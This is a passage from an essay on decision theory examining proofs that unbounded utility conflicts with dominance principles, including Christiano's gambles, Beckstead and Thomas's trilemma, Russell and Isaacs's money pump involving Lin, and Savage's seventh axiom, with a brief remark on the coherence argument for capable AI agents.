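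In his second post, Christiano gives a version that needs only transitivity and a principle that allows ties. If every part of a mixture is at least as good as X, then the mixture is at least as good as X, and likewise for "at most as good". The utilities are now 1, −2, 7, −14, 31 and so on. If we pair X1 with X2, X3 with X4 and so on, each pair is worth 0 (⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 = 0, ⅔ × 7 − ⅓ × 14 = 0), so the whole gamble is at most as good as X0. If we instead leave X1 on its own and pair X2 with X3, X4 with X5 and so on, each pair is worth 1 (−⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 7 = 1, −⅔ × 14 + ⅓ × 31 = 1), so the whole gamble is at least as good as X1. By transitivity, X0 is at least as good as X1, which contradicts the assumption that X1 is better than X0.

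### A proof that allows ties

The second post also improves the proof that uses only good outcomes. Under its dominance principle, Countable Independence, replacing each part of a mixture with something at least as good never makes the mixture worse, even if there are infinitely many parts. An agent that is indifferent between all gambles with infinite expected utility can satisfy this principle. To rule out such agents, Christiano adds the intermediate mixtures principle, which requires that if B is better than A, any chance mixture of the two is better than A and worse than B. An agent violates this principle if it values a 1% chance of an infinitely good gamble the same as having the gamble for certain. Christiano acknowledges that some people may find this premise more controversial than the dominance principle.

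The proof starts with a gamble in which each prize is two-thirds as likely as the one before:

K = ⅓X0 + 2/9 X1 + 4/27 X2 + 8/81 X4 + …

1. Replace X1 with X0, which can't improve the gamble. The result is 5/9 X0 + 4/27 X2 + 8/81 X4 + ….
2. Pair each remaining prize with an equal probability of X0. This only describes the same gamble differently, as 1/9 X0 + 8/27 (½X0 + ½X2) + 16/81 (½X0 + ½X4) + ….
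3. Each coin flip is at least as good as the previous prize in the sequence, so replace the first flip with X1, the second with X2 and so on. The result is

Y = 1/9 X0 + 8/27 X1 + 16/81 X2 + 32/243 X4 + …

None of these steps made the gamble better, so K is at least as good as Y.

Now consider a gamble with a ¾ chance of Y and a ¼ chance of X0. It gives X0 a probability of ¼ + ¾ × 1/9 = ⅓, X1 a probability of ¾ × 8/27 = 2/9, X2 a probability of ¾ × 16/81 = 4/27, and so on, so it is K. Y's prizes other than X0 are all at least as good as X1, so Y is at least as good as 1/9 X0 + 8/9 X1. That mixture is better than X0, so Y is too. By intermediate mixtures, K is therefore worse than Y, which contradicts the three steps.

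With utilities of 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, the prizes contribute the following amounts to each gamble's expected utility:

| | X1 | X2 | X4 | X8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2/9 | 8/27 | 32/81 | 128/243 |
| Y | 8/27 | 32/81 | 128/243 | 512/729 |

The row for Y is the row for K with the first entry removed, so K seems to be worth 2/9 more than Y. But each entry for Y is 4/3 of the entry above it, so Y seems to be worth a third more than K. No two positive finite totals satisfy both conditions.

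The argument depends on the probabilities shrinking slowly. If we apply the same three steps to G, whose probabilities halve each time, we get G again, so we learn only that G is at least as good as itself.

### Whether the proofs rearrange infinite sums

A reader of Christiano's first post objected that the proof rearranges an infinite series. Regrouping or reordering the terms is safe if the series converges absolutely, but otherwise it can change the result. The objection would be right if the proofs added up utilities. For H with utilities 1, −2, 4, −8, …, the expected utility would be ½ − ½ + ½ − ½ + …. Grouping the terms in pairs from the start gives 0, while leaving the first term out of the pairs gives ½. A contradiction reached this way would show only that the series has no sum.

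The plus signs in Christiano's proofs join the parts of a gamble, and the only numbers being regrouped are probabilities. These are never negative and add up to 1, so we can regroup them in any way without changing the total probability of any outcome.

G can be run like the St Petersburg game, with a prize of X0 if the first heads comes on flip one, X1 on flip two, X2 on flip three, and so on. The regrouped game starts in the same way, but the player then flips the coin once more. On heads, the player gets X0. On tails, the player gets X1 if the first stage ended on flip one, X2 if it ended on flip two, X3 if it ended on flip three, and so on. Both games offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities. An agent could still care which game it is playing, but its preferences would then depend on something other than outcomes and their probabilities, and a gamble in these proofs consists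 only of those.

The proofs compare one part with another, and the expected utilities in the examples above are only a check on them. The controversial step is concluding that a whole is better because each of its infinitely many parts is better. This step depends on the dominance principle, not on arithmetic.

Making the replacements in G one at a time shows why the infinite version requires more. After three replacements, the gamble has probability 7/16 of X0, ¼ of X1, ⅛ of X2 and ⅛ of X4, and the rest is unchanged. Compared with G, a probability of 1/16 has moved from X0 to X4. With utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 4, this adds 1/16 × 4 = ¼. After four replacements, a probability of 1/32 has moved from X0 to X8, which again adds ¼. After any finite number of replacements, the gamble is better than G by ¼, but as the number grows, this gain depends on a larger prize with a smaller probability.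 Once we have made all the replacements, no prize has a higher probability than it had in G.

An agent that applies Dominance only to finitely many parts can accept every finite stage of the proof and still reject the conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms permit this because they cover only finite gambles. But the agent needs a reason to trust Dominance for a million parts and not for infinitely many.

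### Beckstead and Thomas's premises

Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar contradiction without assuming expected utility theory. In their opening story, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the holder almost certainly dies that night.

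Any way of evaluating such offers must have one of three features:

- Timidity: sometimes a slight drop in the probability of a payoff is so bad that no increase in the payoff can make up for it, however strictly we define "slight".
- Recklessness: for any certain payoff, and any positive probability, there is some finite payoff that would be better to have with that probability.
- Non-transitivity: sometimes A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

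If timidity is false, we can keep lowering the probability slightly and raising the payoff enough to compensate, until the probability is as small as we like. If betterness is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the original certain payoff, so recklessness is true. Under expected utility theory, recklessness is the same as having no upper limit on utility.

Beckstead and Thomas then use two dominance principles. Outcome-outcome dominance, a form of statewise dominance that allows ties, says that if A is sure to turn out at least as well as B, then A is at least as good as B. Prospect-outcome dominance says that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B.

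A reckless agent can't satisfy both if its preferences are transitive. Because the agent is reckless, for any payoff x₀ there is an x₁ such that a ½ chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, then an x₂ such that a ¼ chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. If the agent values payoffs linearly and x₀ is 1, the next payoffs need only be a little more than 2, 8, 64 and 1,024. Let A be a gamble that pays x₁ with probability ½, x₂ with probability ¼, x₃ with probability ⅛, and so on. A is at least as good as having only its ¼ chance of x₂, which is better than x₁. It is also at least as good as having only its ⅛ chance of x₃, which is better than x₂. By the same reasoning, A is better than each of its outcomes, so by prospect-outcome dominance it is better than itself.

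| Proof | Premise about large values | Dominance principle | Other premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, G | Each outcome is worse than a half chance of the next | A mixture of better parts is better | Antisymmetry |
| Christiano, H | Each outcome outweighs the last in the opposite direction | A mixture of parts that are all better, or all worse, than X is better, or worse, than X | Antisymmetry |
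| Christiano, K | Each outcome is no better than a half chance of the next | Countable Independence | Transitivity, intermediate mixtures |
| Beckstead and Thomas | Recklessness | Outcome-outcome and prospect-outcome dominance | Transitivity |

Christiano says the main difference is that he argues directly from the denial of timidity, while their contradiction uses transitivity and recklessness. This matters for someone who accepts each of the devil's offers but thinks the last ticket is worse than the first. They avoid recklessness by rejecting transitivity. But if they would give up any number of years for a 99.9% chance of ten times as many, they already have the sequence that Christiano's first proof needs. That proof doesn't use transitivity, so they must also give up Dominance or Antisymmetry.

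Beckstead and Thomas use a weaker dominance principle, so their argument also covers agents that reject Independence. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, for example, allows an agent to give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. Suppose such an agent squares its probabilities, so that a half chance of utility 5, and otherwise 0, is worth ¼ × 5 = 1.25. It prefers both this gamble and a certain 1.1 to a certain 1. But an even mixture of the two has a ¾ chance of at least 1.1, including a ¼ chance of 5, so it is worth 9/16 × 1.1 + 1/16 × (5 − 1.1), or about 0.86. The agent therefore prefers a certain 1 to the mixture, although it prefers each part to 1, which violates Independence.

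This agent violates Christiano's Weak Dominance with only two parts, so it rejects a premise of the proof that uses H. It can still satisfy both of Beckstead and Thomas's principles for finite gambles, because it never values a gamble above the gamble's best outcome. If its utility is unbounded, it is also reckless, because a large enough payoff makes up for any squared probability, and so the contradiction applies to it as well.

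Beckstead and Thomas consider this contradiction a serious objection to recklessness. They don't conclude that value must be bounded above, because timid theories have problems too.

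## How an agent with unbounded utility chooses a sure loss

An agent could respond to these proofs by giving up dominance for infinite gambles and continuing to maximize an unbounded utility. Russell and Isaacs argue that such an agent will sometimes choose a sure loss. Their example is Lin, the bidder who values money linearly. She ranks finite gambles by expected value and respects statewise dominance.

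### Lin's trip to Long Beach

Lin has won ticket A, for a St Petersburg game that nobody has played yet. She then sees an advertisement from someone in Long Beach who has ticket B, for the same game played with a different coin. The owner of B offers to trade B plus $100 for A. The round trip costs $50.

1. At home, Lin considers A and B equally good, since they give the same prizes with the same probabilities. Swapping would leave her with B and $50 more, which is better than A, so she goes.
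2. On the doorstep, she reads on her phone that B's coin landed heads on the fourth flip. B is now worth $16, and the swap would bring her $116.
3. Ticket A, whose game is still unplayed, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without swapping.

Lin still has ticket A, but she has spent $50. A has only a 1 in 64 chance of paying more than $116, yet she would have made the same choice whatever B had paid. She would also have refused if the owner had offered a million dollars on top of B.

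| Plan | What Lin ends up with |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | A |
| Go and swap | B and $50 more |
| Go and keep A | A and $50 less |

At home, Lin's preferred plan is to go and then swap. But because she acts on her preferences at each step, she goes and then keeps A, which leaves her exactly $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home, however the two coins land. If someone else advertised a new ticket the next day, she could lose another $50 in the same way.

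This resembles the pump with the switch, in which the player paid to move the switch and then paid to move it back when the coin landed tails. Lin's preferences also change when she learns something, but they change in the same way whatever she learns. By contrast, an agent whose utility stopped rising at 2²⁴ dollars, as in the version of Cramér's proposal described earlier, would value each ticket at $25 and take the $116.

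The story assumes that Lin prefers B plus $50 to A. This follows if she cares only about prizes and their probabilities. If she cares about something else, such as which coin is used, Russell and Isaacs can rely on Completeness instead. If B plus $50 is not better than A, then A is at least as good, so A plus $50 is better than B, and the same story works with the tickets swapped. An agent with a preference gap between the tickets could avoid the sure loss, because it would not prefer to make the trip.

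### An agent that looks ahead

Lin can avoid this loss by predicting her own behaviour. She knows she will keep A whatever she learns, so the trip would only cost her $50, and she stays at home. The pizza diner avoided some of the loss in the same way.

Russell and Isaacs have a variant in which an agent with this much foresight still chooses a sure loss. The owner of B will visit Lin unless she pays $50 to prevent it. During the visit, the owner will tell her how A turned out and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100.

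Lin works backwards. Once she hears that A paid $16, or any other sum, she will pay $100 to swap that sum for B. The visit is therefore certain to leave her with B and $100 less. Before the visit she considers A and B equally good, so she would rather have A and $50 less than B and $100 less. She pays the $50 to prevent the visit.

But Lin could have let the owner come, listened to the result and refused to swap. She would then have had A and kept her $50. She prefers this plan, but she knows that she would abandon it as soon as she heard the result.

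### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

The statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory includes the Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, a traveller who would rather take the train than drive if it snows, and also if it doesn't, should prefer the train before knowing the weather. Savage's principle covers any finite list of possibilities, and Russell and Isaacs extend it to infinite lists.

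The Countable Sure Thing Principle concerns two options, X and Y, and a finite or infinite list of events. Each event has a positive probability, and exactly one of them will happen.

- If Y is at least as good as X given each event, then Y is at least as good as X.
- If Y is also better than X given at least one of the events, then Y is better than X.

Statewise dominance is the special case in which each event determines the outcomes of both X and Y. The new principle is stronger because it also applies when those outcomes remain uncertain given the event.

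Lin violates this principle. Suppose we list the possible results of A: heads on the first flip, heads on the second, and so on. Given any of these results, A is worth a known sum and B is still an unplayed St Petersburg game, so Lin prefers B. By the principle, she should prefer B to A. But if we list the possible results of B instead, she prefers A given each of them, so she should also prefer A to B, and she cannot do both.

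This can't happen if both tickets have finite expected utilities. The expected utility of A would be the average of its expected utilities given each result of B, and likewise for B. If A were better than B given every result of B, it would also be better on average. A St Petersburg ticket has no finite expected utility, and it is better than every prize it can pay.

If the probabilities are known and only outcomes and their probabilities matter, the principle becomes a form of Countable Independence, which Christiano used in his last proof. This form adds only that one strictly better part makes the whole mixture strictly better. Preferences with bounded utility satisfy the principle, and Russell and Isaacs prove exactly which other preferences do.

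### Information, regret and advice

An agent that maximizes a finite expected utility never has a reason to avoid free information. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1966, under some idealizing assumptions, and the walker deciding whether to take an umbrella illustrates it. Without a forecast, the walker's best option is to take the umbrella, which has utility 5. With a perfect forecast, the walker takes it only if rain is coming, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. A useless forecast would do no harm, because the walker could ignore it.

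For Lin, free information can be harmful. If she could commit to the swap before learning B's result, she would end up with B and $50 more. If she learns the result first, she ends up with A and $50 less. She would therefore pay up to $100 to commit before learning the result, or up to a million dollars if the owner had offered a million. In the variant where she pays $50 to prevent the visit, she is also paying to avoid information, this time about her own ticket.

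Lin can also foresee that she will regret her decisions. In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed that a rational person should never foresee this, and called the rule Piaf's maxim, after the singer Edith Piaf. Suppose Lin signs a binding contract at home to swap the tickets. She prefers this to keeping A, but she knows that when B's result comes out, whatever it is, she will wish she hadn't signed. Arntzenius objects to such preferences partly because they lead to dominated strategies, but Russell and Isaacs think foreseeable regret also seems bad in itself.

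In Arntzenius's other argument, a friend who shares your beliefs and values learns something you don't know. The friend can't tell you what it is but can advise you what to do, and it seems obvious that you should follow the advice. Lin can predict, before asking, that a friend who has seen B's result will advise her to keep A, but without the friend she would rather swap.

The problem gets worse if we add a second friend, who has seen A's result but not B's and will advise Lin to swap. Both friends know more than Lin does and want what she wants, yet she can be certain in advance that they will disagree. When expected utilities are finite, two friends with different information may also disagree, but only for some of the results they might have seen.

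### Why the argument carries over from finite cases

Many decision theorists already accept Savage's principle for reasons like these. Under idealized conditions, new information never leads an agent that satisfies the finite principle to follow a dominated strategy, but in some situation it will lead an agent that violates the principle to follow one. Russell and Isaacs claim that nearly identical arguments support the countable principle, except that the agent may learn the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers. They consider such questions normal. For example, nobody looking out of a window starts with a finite list of everything that might be outside.

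Both versions of the argument require an agent that can tell exactly what it has learned. Russell and Isaacs also admit that some arguments for the finite principle do not extend so easily, including arguments about the long run and about sets of bets that the agent considers all at once. Their claim is about the arguments from dominated strategies and the value of information, which they regard as some of the strongest.

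The claim also holds only for people who object to avoiding information. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory violates the finite principle. Buchak accepts that people who follow her theory will sometimes prefer not to know something, so she can accept Lin's behaviour too. But someone who rejects her theory because of this must explain why Lin's behaviour is acceptable.

### Infinitely many bets

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that sure losses prove nothing about an agent in infinite cases, whatever they prove in finite ones.

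In an example from Arntzenius and his co-authors, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple. For each piece, taking it is better than leaving it, whatever she does with the others. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and stays in the garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she is expelled either way but gets more apple. But if she takes every piece, she is expelled. They conclude that Eve need not make the best choice for each piece separately. She should choose among complete sets of pieces, and no set is best, because she could always add one more piece to any finite set.

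They treat bets in the same way. Suppose a fair coin is going to land tails for the first time on some toss, and a gambler called Bill can accept or refuse each of an endless list of bets:

| First tails on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −$46 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

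Bet 1 also loses $1 if tails never comes, which has probability 0. Each bet is favourable by itself. For example, bet 2 has an expected gain of ¼ × $9 − ½ × $4 = $0.25. Any finite set of the bets is favourable too, but accepting all of them loses a dollar for certain. The usual argument from a sure loss assumes that someone who approves of each bet must approve of the whole package. Arntzenius and colleagues reject it for infinite packages, so they see no reason to call Bill irrational for liking each bet.

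They may be right about Bill, but Lin is not in his position. She makes at most two choices and has three plans to compare. Russell and Isaacs accept that following a dominated strategy is no great fault if every available strategy is dominated by another, as in Eve's case. Their argument needs only the narrower rule that an agent should avoid a strategy dominated by an undominated one. Staying at home dominates Lin's plan, and no other plan is sure to turn out at least as well as staying at home. The infinity in her case is the number of possible coin results, so the failure of infinite packages does not excuse her.

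### Later selves

Arntzenius and colleagues have another argument, which does cover cases like Lin's. They describe two lottery tickets whose values are always powers of two. If one ticket is worth $1, the other is worth $2. Otherwise, the other has a 3/7 chance of being worth twice as much and a 4/7 chance of being worth half as much. If one ticket is worth $4, for example, the other is worth 3/7 × $8 + 4/7 × $2, or about $4.57, on average. Someone who knows only one ticket's value would therefore prefer the other ticket. This is possible only because each ticket has an infinite expected value before anyone knows what it is worth.

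A player then takes part in two rounds:

1. The player learns the value of ticket A, and can pay a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A.
2. The player forgets the value of A and learns the value of B, and can pay a cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B.

The player has a good reason to pay each time, since the expected gain is positive and finite. But the two payoffs cancel out, so a player who pays both times is certain to lose two cents that they would have kept by refusing both times.

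Arntzenius and colleagues see no mistake in either decision. The player in round one can't control the player in round two, who will have good reason to pay regardless of what happened earlier. They compare this to two friends who share their winnings and play one round each in separate rooms. The friends want the same thing and both reason correctly, yet they lose two cents. On this view, the player loses money because they can't make a binding commitment, which is not a failure of rationality.

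Some philosophers hold a more general view of this kind, called time-slice rationality, on which no rules of rationality connect a person's choices at different times. If they are right, Lin has done nothing wrong, since each of her choices made sense when she made it.

Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence has nothing to do with infinity, since it can also be used for the player with the switch. Each time the player paid, they got the option they preferred at that moment, and they could not control what they would want after the toss. If the defence works, it answers the objection to Allais's preferences as well as the one to Lin's. Russell and Isaacs also doubt that the argument needs rules about choices over time. It may be enough to ask Lin, before anything happens, which plan she endorses and what she would endorse given each possible result.

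I find the reply convincing against anyone who treats the switch as evidence of irrationality, but it doesn't refute the time-slice view. Someone who holds that view can accept both Lin's preferences and Allais's.

### Keeping to a plan

Lin could also avoid the sure loss by making a plan and sticking to it, a policy called resolute choice. In the original story, she would go to Long Beach and swap, even after seeing that B had paid only $16. In the variant, she would let the owner visit and then keep A. Neither plan is dominated.

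The post *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* suggests that precommitment may rescue unbounded utility, because agents have other reasons to commit to plans. One reason comes from a problem devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver will take a stranded hitchhiker to town only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay him on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, so being able to commit to paying helps him get the ride. The post still favours bounded utility, because commitments are messy and risky and may solve only some of the problems. Arntzenius and colleagues also advise rational agents to welcome any ability to bind themselves, though they don't think an agent without it is irrational.

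Keeping to the plan is demanding for Lin. If she hears in the variant that A has paid $2, she must keep the $2 and refuse to pay $100 more for a ticket that she values above every finite sum. Russell and Isaacs say that resolute choice seems like giving up, because Lin would use decision theory only once, to pick her plan. Gustafsson (2022), who devotes a chapter of his book on money pumps to resolute choice, also rejects it.

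Choosing a whole plan in advance helps Lin, and it also helps agents with other unusual preferences. As we saw earlier, the owner of the egg could avoid trouble this way. The player with the switch could decide before the toss to leave the switch alone, or to move it once and never move it back. An agent that can always choose a plan in advance is much less vulnerable to money pumps, so they give it much less reason to satisfy Independence.

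### Unbounded utility and the coherence argument

Russell and Isaacs are not sure that their own argument succeeds, because some unbounded preferences seem reasonable. One example, taken from Arntzenius and colleagues, is Methuselah. For any positive probability, there is some number of extra years of life such that he would prefer that chance of living them to a guaranteed dollar. If no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar for him, his utility must be unbounded, and he can be led to choose a sure loss in the same way as Lin. Russell and Isaacs see nothing wrong with his preferences, and it troubles them that such preferences lead to dominated strategies.

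The philosopher Zachary Goodsell defends unbounded utility more firmly. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, describes it as shocking that one gamble can be better than another even though the worse gamble is better given any result of the better one. But he thinks that bounded utility has more implausible consequences. Suppose the value of happy lives has a ceiling, and n happy lives are already very close to it. Now compare two gambles:

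- On heads, one person lives happily and gets an extra chocolate bar. On tails, n people live happily, and 99n others die as babies.
- On heads, the same person lives happily without the chocolate bar. On tails, all 100n people live happily.

If n is large enough, an agent with this bounded utility prefers the gamble with the chocolate bar, because the other 99n lives add almost no utility. Goodsell calls this judgement ridiculous. The later paper *Decision theory unbound* (2024) aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. Any such theory must reject the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Unless it also requires agents to keep to their plans, they may follow dominated strategies.

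The coherence argument relies on that promise. The argument's second premise is that sufficiently capable agents do not follow dominated strategies, and it is not limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Lin maximizes expected utility over every finite gamble, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require, but she still follows a dominated strategy. If the premise has no exceptions, a sufficiently capable agent cannot have her preferences.

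Defenders of the coherence argument could restrict the premise to finite gambles. They would then need to explain why a sure loss matters when the agent learns one of a million possible results but not when the number of possible results is infinite. Blaming the loss on later selves, or telling the agent to keep to a plan, does not explain this, because both responses would also excuse violations involving finite gambles.

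This affects the advice to designers more than it affects the forecast. The hospital administrator who counts only lives saved has a fixed budget, so only a limited number of lives are at stake. An AI that values lives in the same way and thinks any number of them might depend on its choices has an unbounded utility function. Its designer can't defend that function by saying it always protects the AI from dominated strategies. The forecast depends on training or competition removing preferences that lead to losses, and preferences like Lin's lead to a loss only if the agent faces a gamble like hers.

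## Whether bounded utility is the only consistent answer

The proofs so far show that an agent cannot have unbounded preferences, rank every infinite gamble and obey dominance at the same time. They don't settle which of these to give up. Bounded utility is the simplest answer, but whether an agent must have it depends on what we require of its preferences beyond the four axioms for finite gambles.

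### What the finite axioms leave open

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers gambles with finitely many outcomes. The post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* gives an example of an agent that maximizes expected utility over these gambles but not over gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

Suppose an agent gives utility 0 to each of the prizes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Let L be a gamble that gives x₁ with probability ½, x₂ with probability ¼, and so on. The expected utility of L is 0, but the agent can value L at 1, as long as it treats finite mixtures containing L consistently. For example, it must value a gamble that gives L or x₁ with equal probability at ½. This agent satisfies all four axioms, even if we apply them to infinite gambles, because Independence and Continuity only concern mixtures of finitely many gambles, and L is not a finite mixture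 of prizes.

The agent is peculiar because it would pay to have L, even though L is certain to yield an outcome the agent values at 0. To rule out such an agent, we need a principle about infinite mixtures. Bounded utility isn't enough, since this agent's utilities for outcomes are already bounded.

The post suggests a stronger standard, that a rational agent maximizes expected utility over all gambles, finite or infinite. Utility must then be bounded, because otherwise a St Petersburg game would have no finite expected utility. Calling the game's value infinite would violate Continuity, because no probability of playing would be exactly as good as a trip to the park. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing would have infinite value, since it shrinks each term in the sum from 1 to a billionth, and infinitely many billionths still have an infinite sum.

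### Savage's seventh axiom

Savage's theory starts further back than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. An option assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and nobody supplies the probabilities. Six of his axioms yield a set of probabilities and a utility function, and they guarantee that the agent maximizes expected utility when its options have finitely many outcomes. The seventh axiom extends this to options with infinitely many outcomes. It has two halves:

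- If A is at least as good as every outcome B could have, A is at least as good as B.
- If every outcome B could have is at least as good as A, B is at least as good as A.

Both halves also apply when the agent considers only what happens given some event. The first half is a version of Beckstead and Thomas's prospect-outcome dominance that allows ties.

Savage's axioms turn out to imply that utility is bounded. The mathematician Peter Fishburn published the proof in 1970, and it uses two St Petersburg games that differ in one case. Suppose utility has no upper limit, and compare S and T, with prizes in units of utility:

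| First heads on flip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S pays | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2ⁿ |
| T pays | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2ⁿ |

1. S and T are both better than any prize that either game can pay, as we saw when we cut the game off after n flips. Here the seventh axiom guarantees that the prizes beyond the cut-off are together at least as good as nothing.
2. S is therefore better than every outcome of T, so by the seventh axiom S is at least as good as T. T is also better than every outcome of S, so T is at least as good as S. The agent must be indifferent between them.
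3. T pays more than S if heads comes on the first flip, and the same otherwise. By the Sure Thing Principle, the agent must prefer T.

The agent can't both prefer T and be indifferent. If utility has a ceiling, the first step of the proof fails. With a ceiling of 2²⁴, for example, S has an expected utility of 25 but can yield much more than that, so it is not better than every outcome of T.

Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, writes that Savage had not foreseen this result. Savage acknowledged it in a footnote to the 1972 second edition of his book. The economist Kenneth Arrow found that similar axioms had the same consequence.

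### Whether to blame the axioms

People draw opposite conclusions from this proof. Defenders of bounded utility accept the axioms and so accept the bound. They point out that a utility function only summarizes an agent's preferences, and that we have no reason to want it to be unbounded if those preferences must satisfy Savage's axioms. Without the seventh axiom, utility can be unbounded, but then nothing guarantees that the agent prefers the infinite gamble with the higher expected utility. Someone who drops the axiom could accept this, but would have to stop comparing infinite gambles by expected utility.

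Many people think that saving twice as many lives is always twice as good, which requires unbounded utility. Defenders of bounded utility reply that this judgement comes from familiar situations with limited numbers of people. For enormous numbers, they trust simple consistency requirements more than a formula for how value grows. They also say that bounded utility can keep rising towards a limit it never reaches, like the utility of money in the earlier example, so extra lives need not stop counting at any point.

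Some of them also claim that Pascal's mugging arises only because people combine unbounded utility with expected utility for infinite gambles. In that puzzle, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the price. I think this claim goes too far. A single offer from a stranger is a finite gamble, and an agent with unbounded utility can accept it without inconsistency. Accepting may be foolish, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

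Critics find it implausible that utility must be bounded, and infer that one of Savage's axioms is wrong. They compare the axioms to those of Euclidean geometry, which seemed obviously true of physical space until physicists found that they conflicted with the behaviour of light and gravity.

One critic has written a replacement for Savage's axioms, modelled on the definition of the area under a curve. Mathematicians start with simple shapes, extend the definition to curves that those shapes approximate, and accept that some curves have no area. For example, a wave that goes up and down forever has a definite area over any finite stretch but not over the whole line, and nobody concludes from this that the line must be finite. Similarly, the new axioms start with options that have finitely many outcomes and then add the infinite options that these approximate. Every agent that satisfies Savage's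 axioms also satisfies the new ones, but the new ones also allow unbounded utility.

One drawback is that S and T both get infinite utility, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though T is sure to yield at least as much and might yield more. Savage's version of the Sure Thing Principle fails for such options. A St Petersburg game in which every second prize is a loss has no defined utility, and the new axioms don't cover the choices of an agent that thinks there is a small chance it will face one. The critic answers that no theory covers everything, and that Savage's axioms exclude even more, including the harmless game with prizes worth 1, 2, 3 and so on.

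The critic also argues that nobody could offer a St Petersburg game, because the bank would need infinite resources, and that an agent doesn't need preferences about offers it can't receive. Defenders of the bound reply that the impossibility of such a bank is at most a fact about our universe, and that we could be wrong about it.

Other writers had mainly blamed Savage's sixth and seventh axioms for ruling out unbounded utility, but Wakker blames Completeness, which in Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every option that anyone could describe. Wakker proves a version of Savage's theorem that relaxes only this requirement and allows unbounded utility. The theorem covers options with finite expected utility, including those whose outcomes have no upper limit.

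An option of this kind passes Wakker's test if we can cap its prizes at some high level and lose almost no expected utility. The game with prizes worth 1, 2, 3 and so on passes, because capping its prizes at 10 lowers its expected utility by only about 0.002. The St Petersburg game fails, because any cap removes infinite expected utility.

However, an agent that gives up Completeness and has no preferences about Christiano's gamble still violates Dominance, because his first proof doesn't assume Completeness.

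Defenders object that an agent facing two unranked options still has to pick one. It does, but as we saw with the egg and the album, picking an option does not show that the agent prefers it or is indifferent. It is harder to tell whether the agent's choices avoid sure losses. An agent with no preference between Lin's two tickets has no reason to make her trip to Long Beach, so it avoids at least that sure loss.

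### Ranked lists of bounded utilities

Savage's theorem gives every outcome a single number as its utility. Russell and Isaacs keep the countable principles without requiring this, and conclude that utility need not be bounded in the usual sense, because an agent can value some things infinitely more than others.

The argument starts from Countable Independence, which rules out preferences that make a gamble better than every outcome it could have. Under this axiom, such a gamble would have to be better than itself, as in Beckstead and Thomas's proof.

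For an agent that has complete and transitive preferences over all these gambles, Russell and Isaacs prove that four conditions are equivalent:

- The agent satisfies Countable Independence.
- The agent satisfies ordinary Independence, and there is no endless sequence of gambles each at least twice as good as the last, relative to a fixed baseline. They call the second part Limitedness.
- We could add outcomes until every gamble was exactly as good as some outcome, while keeping ordinary Independence and dominance.
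- The agent ranks gambles by expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is a ranked list of numbers between −1 and 1.

The third condition connects two of Lin's problems. Her ticket has no fair price, and her preferences lead her to a sure loss. An agent's preferences produce gambles without a fair price, even after we add outcomes, if and only if they violate Countable Independence.

Maggie chooses the gamble with the best chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park to break ties. We can represent her preferences with lists in which the aquarium is (1, 0), the park is (0, 1) and home is (0, 0). To value a gamble, we average the first numbers and then the second numbers, weighting each by its probability. An even chance of the aquarium or home is (½, 0), and an even chance of the aquarium or the park is (½, ½). The first numbers are equal, so Maggie compares the second numbers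 and prefers the gamble with the park. She also prefers a 1% chance of the aquarium, which is (0.01, 0), to the park for certain, because its first number is higher.

The aquarium is infinitely better than the park for Maggie, but every sequence of doublings available to her must end. If she starts with a 1% chance of the park, she can double it six times before a seventh doubling would take it past 100%. She can then move to a tiny chance of the aquarium, say one in a million, which is better than any chance of the park. She can double that 19 times before reaching the same limit.

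The philosopher James Joyce overlooked this possibility when he argued for bounded utility in 1999. He claimed that unbounded utility leads to gambles with infinite utility, and that infinite utility violates dominance. Russell and Isaacs accept the first claim but reject the second. Infinite utility violates dominance only if we represent infinite value by the single symbol ∞, because then a 1% chance of something infinitely good is worth as much as having it for certain. In Maggie's list, a 1% chance of the aquarium is (0.01, 0) and a certain visit is (1, 0), so she prefers the certain visit.

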